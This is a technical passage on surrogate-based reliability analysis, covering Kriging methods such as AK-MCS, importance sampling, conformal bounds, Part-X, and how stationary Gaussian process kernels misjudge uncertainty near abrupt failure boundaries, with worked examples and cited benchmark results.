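Suppose a surrogate labels 99.995% of inputs correctly, and all its mistakes are false-safe. Ignoring sampling error, a pool of a million gives these results:

| True $p$ | Failing inputs | False-safe inputs | Estimated $p$ | Error |
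|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.00995 | −0.5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.00095 | −5% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 50 | 0.00005 | −50% |
| 0.00005 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −100% |

When failures are rare, the surrogate's overall accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of how accurate the estimate is. The estimate can also be accurate even if the surrogate is wrong about which inputs fail. Adding 50 false alarms to the third row would make the estimate exactly right, but the surrogate would still miss half the failing inputs.

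We could average the surrogate's failure probability $\pi(x) = \Phi(-\mu(x)/\sigma(x))$ over the pool instead of counting labels. Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) object in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* that this average mixes the variability of the inputs with the surrogate's uncertainty, and that the two cannot be separated afterwards. If 1% of the operating distribution lies in a poorly tested area where $\pi$ is 2%, that area adds 0.0002 to the estimate, even if nothing there fails.

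### When failures are too rare for the pool

As with random testing, a 10% sampling error requires about $100/p$ inputs, or a pool of 100 million when $p = 10^{-6}$. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025), a million predictions from the slowest surrogate took just over ten minutes on ten processors, so 100 million would take about 17 hours. An AK-MCS search also has to repeat the predictions for its pool after every test.

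*Importance sampling* makes a smaller pool sufficient by drawing inputs from a density $h$ that favours failures. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if $x$ fails and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $h$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p = \int I(x) f(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\frac{f(x)}{h(x)}\,h(x)\,dx$$

The last integral is the average of $I(x)f(x)/h(x)$ over inputs drawn from $h$, which gives the estimator and its variance:

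$$\hat p_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\frac{f(x_i)}{h(x_i)}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat p_{\text{IS}}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\int I(x)\frac{f(x)^2}{h(x)}\,dx - p^2\right)$$

The estimator is unbiased if $h$ is positive wherever the system can fail. The variance is zero when $h(x) = I(x)f(x)/p$, because then every draw fails and has weight $p$. Practical methods try to approximate this density, since computing it exactly requires $p$ and the failure boundary, which are unknown.

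For example, suppose a single input follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails above 3.7, so that $p$ is about 0.0001. Random sampling needs about 930,000 draws for a 10% error, while drawing from a normal distribution centred on 3.7 needs about 420. But if the system also fails below −3.7, all 420 draws will almost certainly miss the second region. The estimate will then be about half the true value, and the spread of the weights will not reveal the error. The estimator is still unbiased in theory because a draw from the missed region would have an enormous weight, but such a draw almost never occurs.

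Echard, Gayton and colleagues (2013) apply this idea to AK-MCS in *A combined Importance Sampling and Kriging reliability method for small failure probabilities*. Their method, AK-IS, uses the first-order reliability method to locate the most probable failure point, draws the pool around it, and labels the pool with the surrogate. Li, Geng and Chen (2023), in *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis*, warn that methods relying on a most probable point have trouble when there are several. Persoons, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *A new reliability method combining adaptive Kriging and active variance reduction*, instead build up a mixture of normal distributions, which can cover more than one region.

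*Subset simulation* replaces one rare event with a sequence of more common ones. It uses falling thresholds $t_1 > t_2 > \dots > t_m = 0$:

$$p = P(g \le t_1)\prod_{k=2}^{m} P(g \le t_k \mid g \le t_{k-1})$$

If each factor is 0.1, the product of four is $p = 0.0001$. The algorithm draws perhaps a thousand inputs and sets $t_1$ so that a tenth of them score below it. It starts a Markov chain from each of those hundred, a random walk that follows the operating distribution but rejects any step to a score above $t_1$. The chains produce a new thousand inputs, and the algorithm sets $t_2$ so that a tenth of these score below it. It repeats this until the threshold reaches zero.

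*Assessing small failure probabilities by AK–SS* (2016) introduced AK-SS, which combines subset simulation with a Gaussian process. *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026) describes one way to train the surrogate level by level. At each level, the method shifts the predicted scores by the current threshold, chooses tests by $U$ as if that threshold were the failure boundary, and moves to the next level when the estimated factor stops changing. Li and colleagues point out that approximating all these intermediate boundaries can take many tests.

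A simpler alternative is to draw the pool from a wider normal distribution and tune its width during the search. *Extension of AK-MCS for the efficient computation of very small failure probabilities* demonstrates this on formulas with two to eight inputs and failure probabilities of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$.

These methods reduce sampling error. As long as the surrogate supplies the labels, though, a false-safe input still counts as safe.

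### Correcting the surrogate with real tests

Dubourg and colleagues use the surrogate only to decide where to sample, and let real tests settle which inputs fail. They draw from a density proportional to $\pi(x)f(x)$. Substituting it into the importance-sampling formula splits the failure probability into two factors:

$$p = p_\varepsilon \times \alpha, \qquad p_\varepsilon = \int \pi(x) f(x)\,dx, \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\frac{I(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]$$

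The surrogate alone gives $p_\varepsilon$. The correction $\alpha$ comes from new tests of the real system at inputs drawn from $h$, and it is close to 1 if the surrogate is accurate. The product $p_\varepsilon \alpha$ is unbiased even with a poor surrogate, provided that $\pi$ is positive wherever the system fails. A failing region that the surrogate classifies as safe with high confidence is still a practical problem, because the method will hardly ever draw from it.

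The correction can also take far more tests than training the surrogate. On a simple formula with failure probabilities between 0.0017 and 0.005, Dubourg and colleagues aimed for a 2% error. With two inputs, they needed 12 training tests and 100 correction tests. With 100 inputs, they needed 600 training tests and 2,100 correction tests, compared with 1.45 million tests for random testing. A model of a buckling roof with 93 inputs required more than 9,000 simulations to reach an error of about 14%.

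Booth and Renganathan aim for a budget in the hundreds and consider importance sampling too variable at that scale. They noticed that the plug-in estimate often stops improving well before the budget runs out. On the two-input Herbie function, which has four failure regions, a surrogate with 100 tests estimated $p$ as well as one with 150. Their two-stage design spends the remaining tests differently:

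1. Draw a fixed pool of $M$ inputs from the operating distribution and run a small, evenly spread set of initial tests.
2. Search for the failure boundary anywhere in the input space, using the pass/fail entropy. Recompute the plug-in estimate after every ten tests.
3. End this stage when two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than its sampling error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/M}$, and the tests have found at least ten failures.
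4. Spend all remaining tests on the pool inputs with the highest entropy, and refit the surrogate.

The final estimate uses real results for the set $T$ of pool inputs tested in step 4 and predictions for the rest:

$$\hat p_{\text{hyb}} = \frac{1}{M}\left[\sum_{x_i \in T}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \le 0] + \sum_{x_i \notin T}\mathbf{1}[\mu(x_i) \le 0]\right]$$

This corrects mistakes on inputs where the surrogate's prediction was uncertain. The resulting estimate is unbiased only if failures mislabeled as safe and false alarms cancel on average among the untested inputs, and nothing in the design ensures that. A few hundred tests can directly correct at most a few hundred labels in a pool of millions, so any wider improvement comes from refitting the surrogate.

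Booth and Renganathan repeated each of four experiments 30 times:

| Function | Inputs | True $p$ | Total tests | Pool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie | 2 | 0.000075 | 150 | 35 million |
| Ishigami | 3 | 0.00019 | 300 | 15 million |
| Plateau | 4 | 0.00043 | 200 | 3.5 million |
| Hartmann | 6 | 0.00001 | 600 | 100 million |

The two-stage design beat a continued boundary search on every function except Herbie, where they performed about equally. Importance sampling was right on average but varied the most between runs. In an aircraft wing simulation with seven inputs, where each test takes nearly half an hour, two runs of the two-stage design with 500 tests each gave failure probabilities of 0.000337 and 0.000343. The agreement is encouraging, but the true value is unknown, and both runs could be wrong in the same way.

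The same two researchers took nearly the opposite view a year later. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, argue that the sampling density matters most, and that each test should improve both the density and the surrogate. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all tests so far and compute $\pi(x)$ for a pool of ten million inputs.
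2. Place a small normal distribution on each pool input, weighted by $\pi(x)^{0.97}$, and add them up to get a smooth density concentrated on likely failures.
3. Mix in a share of the operating distribution. This share shrinks slowly enough that the method never stops exploring.
4. Draw five inputs from the mixture and test them.

Let $\hat I(x)$ be 1 where the surrogate predicts failure and 0 elsewhere, and let $\bar q$ be the average of all the sampling densities used so far, weighted by how many tests came from each. The estimate is a surrogate term plus a correction:

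$$\hat p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat I(\tilde x_j)\frac{f(\tilde x_j)}{\bar q(\tilde x_j)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[I(x_i) - \hat I(x_i)\right]\frac{f(x_i)}{\bar q(x_i)}$$

The $M$ inputs $\tilde x_j$ need only surrogate predictions, while the $N$ inputs $x_i$ are real tests. Renganathan and Booth present the estimate as unbiased, but their proof treats the sampling densities as fixed in advance. In fact, each density depends on earlier results. A more serious problem is that the correction reuses the tests that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process fitted to noiseless scores reproduces them exactly, so $I(x_i) - \hat I(x_i)$ is zero at every training input. At most, the latest batch of five tests can contribute. The correction would be unbiased only if the tests were independent of the surrogate, as in the method of Dubourg and colleagues.

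The method nonetheless gave good estimates in experiments, each repeated ten times. On the Herbie function, the estimate settled after about 100 tests when $p$ was 0.002 and about 200 when it was 0.00009. The estimate took about 75 tests to settle for a loaded beam with four inputs ($p = 0.00035$) and fewer than 100 for a twisted shaft with five ($p = 0.0000047$). The method also did well on the four-branch function with a few hundred tests. This accuracy probably comes from a well-trained surrogate rather than from the correction. Without the surrogate term, a version using only the real results consistently underestimated $p$ on the Herbie function.

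### Deciding when to stop

AK-MCS stops when the smallest $U$ in the pool reaches 2, at which point every label has at most a 2.3% chance of being wrong under the surrogate. Testers who use EFF usually stop when the largest EFF value falls below 0.001. That threshold depends on the units of the score, so switching from metres to millimetres would change when the search ends.

Wang and Shafieezadeh (2020), in *REAK*, object that neither threshold is directly related to the error in $p$ and that both often lead to unnecessary tests, so they estimate the error instead. The sum of the mislabelling probabilities $\Phi(-U)$ over the inputs labelled safe is the expected number of inputs wrongly labelled safe, and the sum over the inputs labelled failing is the expected number of false alarms. REAK refines the surrogate on the most common inputs first, applies this calculation to the rest, and stops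 when an approximate upper bound on the relative error falls below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the surrogate predicts 400 failures, and 5,000 of the inputs it labels safe each have a 0.4% chance of failing. We expect 20 of those 5,000 to fail, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the mistakes are independent. The upper 95% limit is about 29, so the true number of failures could be 429, which would make the estimate 7% too low. If the search stops only when this possible error is below 5%, it would continue.

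On the four-branch function, REAK with a 5% threshold stopped after 60 tests with a true error of 2.2%. AK-MCS used 125 tests and had an error of 0.07%, which is more accuracy than many engineers need. Both methods compare their estimate with the real failures in the same pool, which doesn't account for sampling error, so they also enlarge the pool until its relative sampling error is small enough.

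The independence assumption is doubtful, as Wang and Shafieezadeh acknowledge. If the 5,000 uncertain inputs were close neighbours, they might all pass or all fail together. The expected number of false-safe inputs would still be 20, but there would be a 0.4% chance that all 5,000 were false-safe and a 99.6% chance that none were.

Moustapha and colleagues recommend computing the estimate twice, once with all predictions raised by about two standard deviations and once with all of them lowered by as much, and stopping when these two bounds are close. This rule avoids the independence assumption, but like $U$ and REAK it relies on the surrogate's own standard deviations. If those are too small, all three rules can stop at a wrong answer.

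### Conformal AK-MCS

Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot (2026), in *AK-MCS-C²*, replace these error bars with intervals based on the surrogate's actual mistakes. Their method uses *conformal prediction*, which turns a model's past errors into prediction intervals without assuming that the errors are normal. It leaves out each test in turn, predicts its score from the others, and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation:

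$$R_i = \frac{|g(x_i) - \mu_{-i}(x_i)|}{\sigma_{-i}(x_i)}$$

The subscript $-i$ means that the surrogate was fitted without test $i$. If the surrogate's error bars are right, about nine in ten of these ratios will be below 1.64. If the cutoff that nine in ten fall below is 3 instead, the error bars are too narrow, and the correction makes the intervals nearly twice as wide.

The search next tests the pool input with the widest interval among those whose intervals contain zero. The share of the pool whose entire interval is at or below zero gives a lower bound on $p$, and the share whose interval includes any value at or below zero gives an upper bound. The search stops when the bounds differ by at most 0.001.

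A new input's score is guaranteed to fall inside its interval with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$, or $1 - \alpha$ for a more cautious version with wider intervals. Jaber and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which gives 80% and 90%. These probabilities are averages over possible sets of tests and new inputs, so they don't guarantee coverage for a particular input or for the tests an engineer has actually run. They also don't apply to the bounds on $p$. If 0.2% of inputs fail, intervals with 90% coverage could miss the score of every failing input.

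The guarantee also requires the tests and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the operating distribution meet this requirement, but actively chosen tests do not, because each depends on earlier results and they concentrate in particular areas, while the new input comes from the operating distribution. Jaber and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a correction to future work. The theorem therefore does not apply to the search as they run it, and the evidence for its intervals is experimental.

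They ran each experiment 50 times with a pool of 10,000. The table gives the median error in $p$ and number of tests, along with the share of untested pool inputs whose real score fell inside the cautious version's intervals:

| Problem | True $p$ | $U$ | EFF | Cautious conformal | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, easier | 0.0045 | −0.2%, 59 tests | +2.0%, 51 | +0.9%, 66 | 89% |
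| Four-branch, harder | 0.0022 | −8.1%, 47 | −3.6%, 47 | −5.8%, 53 | 91% |
| Rastrigin (many failure regions) | 0.073 | −25.7%, 409 | +0.7%, 564 | −0.3%, 541 | 97% |
| Oscillator with six inputs | 0.039 | −1.7%, 118 | +5.5%, 32 | −1.5%, 105 | 91% |

Coverage of the cautious intervals stayed close to or above 90% despite the broken assumption. On the oscillator, coverage of the less cautious intervals started near 90% and fell to 80% as the tests gathered around the boundary. An engineer could not see this drop on a real system, because measuring coverage requires the real scores of untested inputs. Jaber and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the test budget to check coverage.

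None of these failures is very rare, and the stopping rule would need to change for much rarer ones. A gap of 0.001 between the bounds is almost half of $p$ on the harder four-branch problem. If the true $p$ were 0.0001, the search could stop with bounds of 0 and 0.001.

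## Can the search miss a whole failure region?

Suppose a failure region fills one thousandth of the search space. A random test has a 99.9% chance of missing it, so 200 random tests all miss it with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%. Getting a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3,000 tests. If 200 random tests all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that failures fill less than about 1.5% of the space.

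A surrogate does better only if scores outside the region help locate it. Suppose the score falls gradually towards the region from every side, and this slope fills a tenth of the search space. Fifty random tests would all miss the slope only 0.5% of the time. Once a test returns a low score, the surrogate predicts other low scores nearby, and later tests can follow the slope down to the failures.

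Suppose the score is 2 everywhere outside the failure region and drops below zero at its edge. Every test outside the region returns 2, as it would if the system never failed. The surrogate is therefore the same in both cases, so no acquisition function computed from it can guide the search toward the region, and the search can find it only by chance.

Discovering a new failure region is thus a different task from refining a known one. $U$ and the pass/fail entropy are good at refining because they place tests where the surrogate's prediction of the score's sign is uncertain. They place none in an undiscovered region that the surrogate predicts is safe with high confidence, which is why $U$ underestimated $p$ by about a quarter on the Rastrigin function. Jaber and colleagues explain that the predicted standard deviation shrank around the regions already explored, so $U$ passed its stopping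 threshold while other regions remained undiscovered.

### What Yeh's comparison found

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, measured how often a search misses a failure region and whether this depends on how it looks for the next test. Yeh compared ranking a pool, as AK-MCS does, with running an optimiser over the continuous input space, on eleven problems with 2 to 100 inputs. For each problem, all methods used the same initial tests, pool, stopping rule and type of Gaussian process, with a stationary squared-exponential kernel. Each run could use at most 100 tests plus ten per input.

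Yeh set the hypotheses and statistical tests in a private timestamped record before the main runs, and logged 13 later amendments. The main hypothesis concerned a hybrid optimiser, which explores with a swarm of candidate points and then refines the best ones by following gradients. The hybrid was no better than the other methods. In 66 accuracy comparisons with optimisers that used the same acquisition function, it won 6, tied 41 and lost 19. Against pool methods, it won none of 44 comparisons and lost 21.

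A secondary hypothesis, also fixed before the main runs, concerned three systems with four failure regions each. Two were versions of the four-branch function. The third had 20 standard normal inputs and failed when the first input left the range −3 to 3 or the second left the range −3.5 to 3.25. Its four regions meet at the corners, but so few inputs fall there that the regions are effectively separate. Yeh called a region *learned* if the surrogate's estimate of its probability was between half and double the true value. The table shows how often at least one region was not learned when the search chose one test at a time. The last row is calculated from Yeh's totals.

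| How the search found the next test | Runs with an unlearned region |
|---|---|
| Gradient search from several starting points | 59 of 60 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser | 39 of 60 |
| Hybrid of swarm and gradient search | 16 of 60 |
| Swarm search, genetic algorithm and AK-MCS pool, combined | 9 of 180 |

Yeh predicted that optimisers using a population of candidates would miss fewer regions than gradient search. This held for the swarm and the genetic algorithm on all three systems, but CMA-ES did badly on both four-branch functions. Yeh chose the definition of "learned" after trial runs of the gradient search, so it isn't entirely independent of the results. However, loosening it to a range from a third to three times the true value changed almost nothing.

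Gradient search was weak mainly when it chose tests one at a time. When it chose eight at once, the acquisition function included a penalty for similar tests, which spread them out. On one of the four-branch functions, gradient search then learned every region in all 20 runs, while the genetic algorithm left one region unlearned in 17 of 20.

The findings about the failure probability are exploratory, since Yeh did not specify them in advance. They cover 1,660 runs on systems with several regions, including a 100-input system that Yeh added after seeing the first results. In 198 of these runs, at least one region was unlearned, and all 198 underestimated $p$. The definition of "unlearned" makes underestimation likely but not inevitable. A region could also have counted as unlearned because its estimate was too high, or overestimates elsewhere could have offset the underestimate, but neither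 happened. In the worst run on the 20-input system, the estimate of $p$ was 6% of the true value.

Of the 198 runs, 17 met the stopping rule, with estimates between 0.38 and 0.89 of the true $p$. The other 181 used up their tests without meeting it, so the tester at least knows something is wrong. Across all 1,660 runs, 487 met the rule, and about 3.5% of those had an unlearned region. Thirteen of the 17 used tests from a pool, so using a pool does not make the rule safe.

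These benchmarks are also fairly favourable to the search. On the 20-input system, the score falls steadily as an input approaches its limit, so even the scores of distant tests help locate each failure region. Yeh's results therefore show how often a search misses regions it could have found from the scores, but not how often it would miss a region that has no effect on the scores of distant tests.

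### Why a better optimiser can give a worse estimate

A continuous search that minimised $U$ could settle on parts of the predicted boundary too remote for the system ever to encounter. Yeh therefore weighted by the density $f$. When choosing a single test, every continuous search except the genetic algorithm maximised $\Phi(-U(x))\, f(x)$. The first factor is one half everywhere on the predicted boundary, so along the boundary the product is largest where the density is highest, at the most probable failure point. An accurate optimiser can keep returning to that point even when another test there would add almost nothing.

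When there are several failure regions, most of the tests can go to the nearest one. In the 20-input system, the boundary at −3.5 has only a fifth of the density of the boundary at 3. An input on the farther boundary therefore always scores lower than one on the nearer boundary, even if the surrogate has already located the nearer one very precisely. As the surrogate locates a boundary more precisely, the peak in the acquisition function gets narrower. Gradient search can still find it, but a rough search will often miss it and test somewhere more useful.

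This problem can occur even with a single failure region, as Yeh found with a model of a 23-bar truss that has ten inputs and apparently one most probable failure point. The optimiser that was most successful at maximising the acquisition function gave the worst estimate of the failure probability. CMA-ES came very close to the best known maximum in 96% of the search states checked, but its median estimate was 0.31 of the true probability. The figures were 88% and 0.73 for the hybrid, and 84% and 0.92 for the gradient search. AK-MCS, which chooses points from a pool, had a median of 1.01.

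The three optimisers placed their tests at a median distance of 0.4 to 0.8 from the most probable failure point, compared with 3.5 for AK-MCS. Most failing inputs are not close to that point. If the boundary is roughly flat and the ten input variables are standard normal, a failing input varies freely in the nine directions along the boundary, which puts it about $\sqrt{9} = 3$ units away. With 100 variables, the distance is about 10. So tests clustered around the most probable failure point can leave most of the failure region false-safe.

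Yeh noticed this pattern only after seeing the truss results, then planned two follow-up analyses. In the first, Yeh took saved states from the truss runs and added one test to each. Excluding ties, testing the point chosen from the pool reduced the false-safe probability more than testing the best known maximum of the acquisition function in 56 of 73 distinct states. The second analysis covered other problems with one most probable failure point. Methods that tested farther from this point gave higher estimates relative to the true value in 16 of 20 comparisons.

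Neither analysis isolates the density weighting as the cause, but a small experiment on the four-branch function suggests that it is. In five runs with density weighting, a pool search underestimated $p$ by a median of 11%, while the median error without the weighting was 0.9%.

A pool drawn from the operating distribution has two advantages. It contains candidates from every region in proportion to the region's probability, so a pool of a million includes about 230 inputs from the rarest region of the 20-input system. In contrast, 300 random tests, the most a run could use on that system, would hit that region only about 7% of the time. The pool is also finite, so it seldom contains an input exactly on a well-located boundary, which makes the search more likely to move on. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) also warns that the entropy can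 be hard to optimise numerically, and Yeh cites its observation that some randomness in the search helps.

### Spread, check or repeat the tests

**Space-filling tests** are good for finding slopes but poor for finding small isolated regions. If each of $n$ tests is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that at least one hits a region filling a fraction $v$ of the space is at most $nv$. This limit also applies to Latin hypercube sampling. With 200 independent random tests, the chance of hitting our region of one thousandth is 18%, and spreading the tests out can raise it to at most 20%.

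A fixed grid of tests can be guaranteed to hit a failure region only if the tester knows the smallest width the region could have. If the region could be as small as a cube a tenth as wide as the search space, the grid needs at least 100 tests with two inputs and at least a million with six.

**Coverage checks** measure whether the tests have reached every failure region. Yeh counted a region as covered if at least one test lay within one standard deviation of its boundary. On the 100-input system, gradient search left a region uncovered in only 1 of 20 runs, but it left a region unlearned in 14. The median estimate for the rarest region was 22% of its true probability. The estimate for a covered region can therefore be badly wrong. The check also requires knowing where the regions are. When they are unknown, Yeh recommends checking how widely the tests are spread or using independent validation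 tests, but did not try either.

Independent validation tests can bound the surrogate's error rate if the tester draws them from the operating distribution and keeps them out of the search. If the surrogate correctly labels all 50 held-out tests, we can be 95% confident that it mislabels less than about 6% of future inputs. Fifty tests could therefore reveal a large missed region, but showing that the surrogate mislabels less than one input in a thousand would take about 3,000, again with no errors, which is too many for a slow simulator.

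The conformal method uses the surrogate's errors on its own tests instead. On the Rastrigin function, Jaber and colleagues found that these errors stayed large in underexplored areas, so the search continued and found the missing regions. This works only if the surrogate has predicted some earlier test badly. If all the failures lie in one abrupt region that no test has hit, the errors will be small and the intervals narrow.

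**Restarting the optimiser** did not prevent the 59 failures in Yeh's comparison. The gradient search already used ten restarts for every test, with starting points chosen from 512 random points. More restarts make the search more likely to find the highest point of the acquisition function, which doesn't help if that point is in the wrong place.

Repeating the whole search with new initial tests offers better protection. The 17 bad runs that the stopping rule accepted came from only seven combinations of problem and starting tests, so the same unlucky start often led to bad results with several methods. But agreement between repeated searches is weak evidence if they share a flaw. Over 50 Rastrigin runs with $U$, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 13% of their mean, so most repetitions would have given similar estimates that were much too low.

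### Part-X divides the search space

In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) give each part of the search space its own surrogate, so that one well-explored area cannot make the model overconfident about another. The algorithm starts with the whole space as one box and works as follows:

1. Bring each undecided box up to a minimum number of tests using Latin hypercube sampling, and fit a separate Gaussian process to each box.
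2. Add tests where the surrogate expects the largest improvement on the lowest score found in that box.
3. Compute lower and upper limits for the predicted score at many points in the box. Label the box safe if all the lower limits are above zero, or failing if all the upper limits are below zero.
4. Cut each undecided box in half along a randomly chosen input and repeat. Stop when every box has a label or is too small to cut, or when the tests run out.

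The algorithm continues to run some tests in labelled boxes and removes a label if new results contradict it, so the search can recover from mistakes. However, it allocates these tests in proportion to the predicted probability of failure, so a box that is confidently but wrongly labelled safe will get few of them.

Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the system failed if the aircraft hit the ground within 15 seconds. They changed the starting altitude to make failures rarer, and ran Part-X and random testing 50 times each at every altitude, with up to 5,000 tests per run.

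| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a failure | Random runs that found a failure | Part-X estimate of failing volume, in millionths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 (671–702) |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 (0–12.0) |
| 2,338.2 | 23 | 6 | 4.2 (0–10.3) |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 (0–9.3) |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 (0–8.8) |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 (0–0.05) |

Part-X found rare failures more often than random testing. But at 2,338.4 feet, where the aircraft can crash, 46 of the 50 runs found no crash. The estimated failing volume was also nearly the same as at 2,338.5 feet, where no run found a crash. If the interval for the failing volume includes zero, there may be no failures at all, and the tester has to decide whether the upper limit is tolerable. That limit applies to volume in the search space, so it would need reweighting by the operating distribution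 before it applied to $p$.

Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, in the 2023 journal version, present the method as a way to compute the probability that failures exist but remain undiscovered. A tester could then keep adding tests until that probability is low enough. The 2021 theorems bound the volume of wrongly labelled boxes. They start from a result in learning theory, which limits the error rate in a box with $n$ tests to

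$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/q) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level and $q$ is a probability computed from the surrogate. With 40 tests, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $q = 0.5$, $\delta$ is about 0.30. The minimum probability that the bound on volume holds is the product of $1 - \delta$ over all labelled boxes. For ten such boxes, this is about 3%, so a useful guarantee would take many more tests per box.

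The proof also treats the tests as a random sample, although Part-X chooses many of them based on earlier results. Two of the main theorems assume that the wrongly labelled volume is already within the allowed tolerance, and the argument for removing this condition uses bounds that depend on it.

The theorems also require a bounded score that is smooth within each of a set of subregions, a Gaussian process with known kernel parameters, and an initial surrogate that passes *cross-validation*, meaning it predicts each test's score well from the others. Cross-validation gives little protection against missing a small, abrupt failure region, because if every initial test falls outside the region and returns a score of 2, the surrogate will predict each of those scores perfectly.

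## Why does a stationary kernel mislead near a sharp failure boundary?

Many systems score about the same across most of the input space and then fail abruptly. A long length-scale suits the flat areas, where we can predict scores across a wide neighbourhood from one test. The drop needs a short length-scale, because scores on one side are a poor guide to scores on the other. A stationary kernel uses the same length-scale for both. Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, show this on a function with two flat areas and a steep drop between them. Fitted to 15 random tests, a stationary surrogate compromised between smoothing out the drop and adding false variation to the flat areas.

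### An example with two tests

Suppose a system has one input and its true score is +1 below $x = 0.5$ and −1 above it. An engineer tests 0.4, which scores +1, and 0.6, which scores −1. The surrogate is a Gaussian process with zero mean, unit variance and a squared-exponential kernel. We want its prediction at 0.2, which is safe and lies 0.2 from the nearest test.

Write $\rho$ for the correlation between the two tests, $a$ for the correlation between 0.2 and 0.4, and $b$ for the correlation between 0.2 and 0.6. With scores of +1 and −1, the general formulas reduce to

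$$\mu = \frac{a - b}{1 - \rho}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1 - \rho^2}$$

| Quantity | Length-scale 0.3 | Length-scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ and $a$ (0.2 apart) | $e^{-0.04/0.18} = 0.801$ | $e^{-0.04/0.02} = 0.135$ |
| $b$ (0.4 apart) | $e^{-0.16/0.18} = 0.411$ | $e^{-0.16/0.02} = 0.0003$ |
| $\mu$ | $0.390/0.199 = 1.96$ | $0.135/0.865 = 0.16$ |
| $\sigma$ | $\sqrt{1 - 0.789} = 0.46$ | $\sqrt{1 - 0.019} = 0.99$ |
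| Chance of failure, $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ | about 1 in 100,000 | 44% |

With a length-scale of 0.3, the surrogate almost rules out an isolated failure at 0.2, although nobody has tested near there. The kernel assumes that scores at inputs 0.2 apart are usually similar, so the functions that fit both tests fall steeply between them, and most are even higher at slightly lower inputs. This makes the predicted score nearly twice as high as any score the system can return. Bracketing the drop more tightly, with tests at 0.45 and 0.55, would have made the surrogate more confident about the untested region where the score is flat. Its prediction at 0.2 would have been 3.71, with a standard deviation of 0.50.

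With a length-scale of 0.1, the predicted chance of failure is close to the model's prior of 50%. Each test is informative only about nearby inputs, so the search will use many tests to confirm that flat, safe regions are safe. With a length-scale of 0.2, the predicted chance is 5%. The two tests contain almost no evidence about 0.2, so the prediction comes mostly from the kernel.

In this example, the predicted score has the right sign everywhere, whichever length-scale we use. By symmetry, it is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so the plug-in estimate of the failure probability would be exact. But the length-scale makes the error bars wrong, and we use them to decide where to test next and when to stop.

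### How fitting chooses the length-scale

Maximising the marginal likelihood doesn't solve this problem. With only these two tests, the likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale shrinks towards zero, because a shorter length-scale treats their opposite scores as less correlated, even though the tests are so close together. Adding tests where the score barely changes pushes the fitted length-scale back up.

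We can calculate this exactly for the Matérn 1/2 kernel. With one input, each score then depends on the earlier ones only through its nearest neighbour, so the likelihood is a product over neighbouring pairs. If $n$ equally spaced tests, a distance $h$ apart, return +1 on one side of a single jump and −1 on the other, and the variance is fixed at 1, the best-fitting length-scale is

$$\hat\ell = \frac{h}{\ln\left(\frac{n-1}{n-3}\right)}$$

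for $n$ of at least 4. Four tests spaced 0.1 apart give 0.09. Ten tests with the same spacing give 0.40. The jump is the same in both cases, and the only difference is how much flat ground the tests cover.

Active learning then adds tests near the boundary. Suppose the ten tests run from 0.05 to 0.95 and the search adds one at 0.49 and one at 0.51, on either side of the jump. The best-fitting length-scale falls from 0.40 to about 0.075. Halfway between two passing tests in the flat region, the predicted chance of failure rises from 0.25% to 14%, although neither new test was near there. If we also fit the variance, it can rise instead of the length-scale falling, with a similar effect. The same thing happened in Moran and Morato's problem with 40 inputs.

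The opposite error occurs when no test has failed yet. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) proves that the best-fitting length-scale is infinite if all the scores differ from the prior mean by the same constant. For example, if the prior mean is zero and every test so far has returned exactly 2, the fitted surrogate predicts 2 everywhere with no uncertainty. Fitting the variance too does not prevent this. Fitting a constant mean doesn't help either, because the mean becomes 2 and leaves no variation from which to estimate anything. Software usually caps the length-scale, so the surrogate's remaining uncertainty depends on the cap the programmer chose.

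### What goes wrong in the search

Under a stationary kernel, the predicted variance depends only on how far away the other tests are, so the surrogate cannot represent one area as harder than another. Sauer, Gramacy and Higdon (2021), in *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates*, fitted stationary surrogates to a function that is wiggly in one part and flat in another, and chose tests to reduce the average predicted variance. A person looking at the data would put more tests in the wiggly part, but this method did not. Sauer and colleagues attribute this to the stationary kernel rather than the acquisition function.

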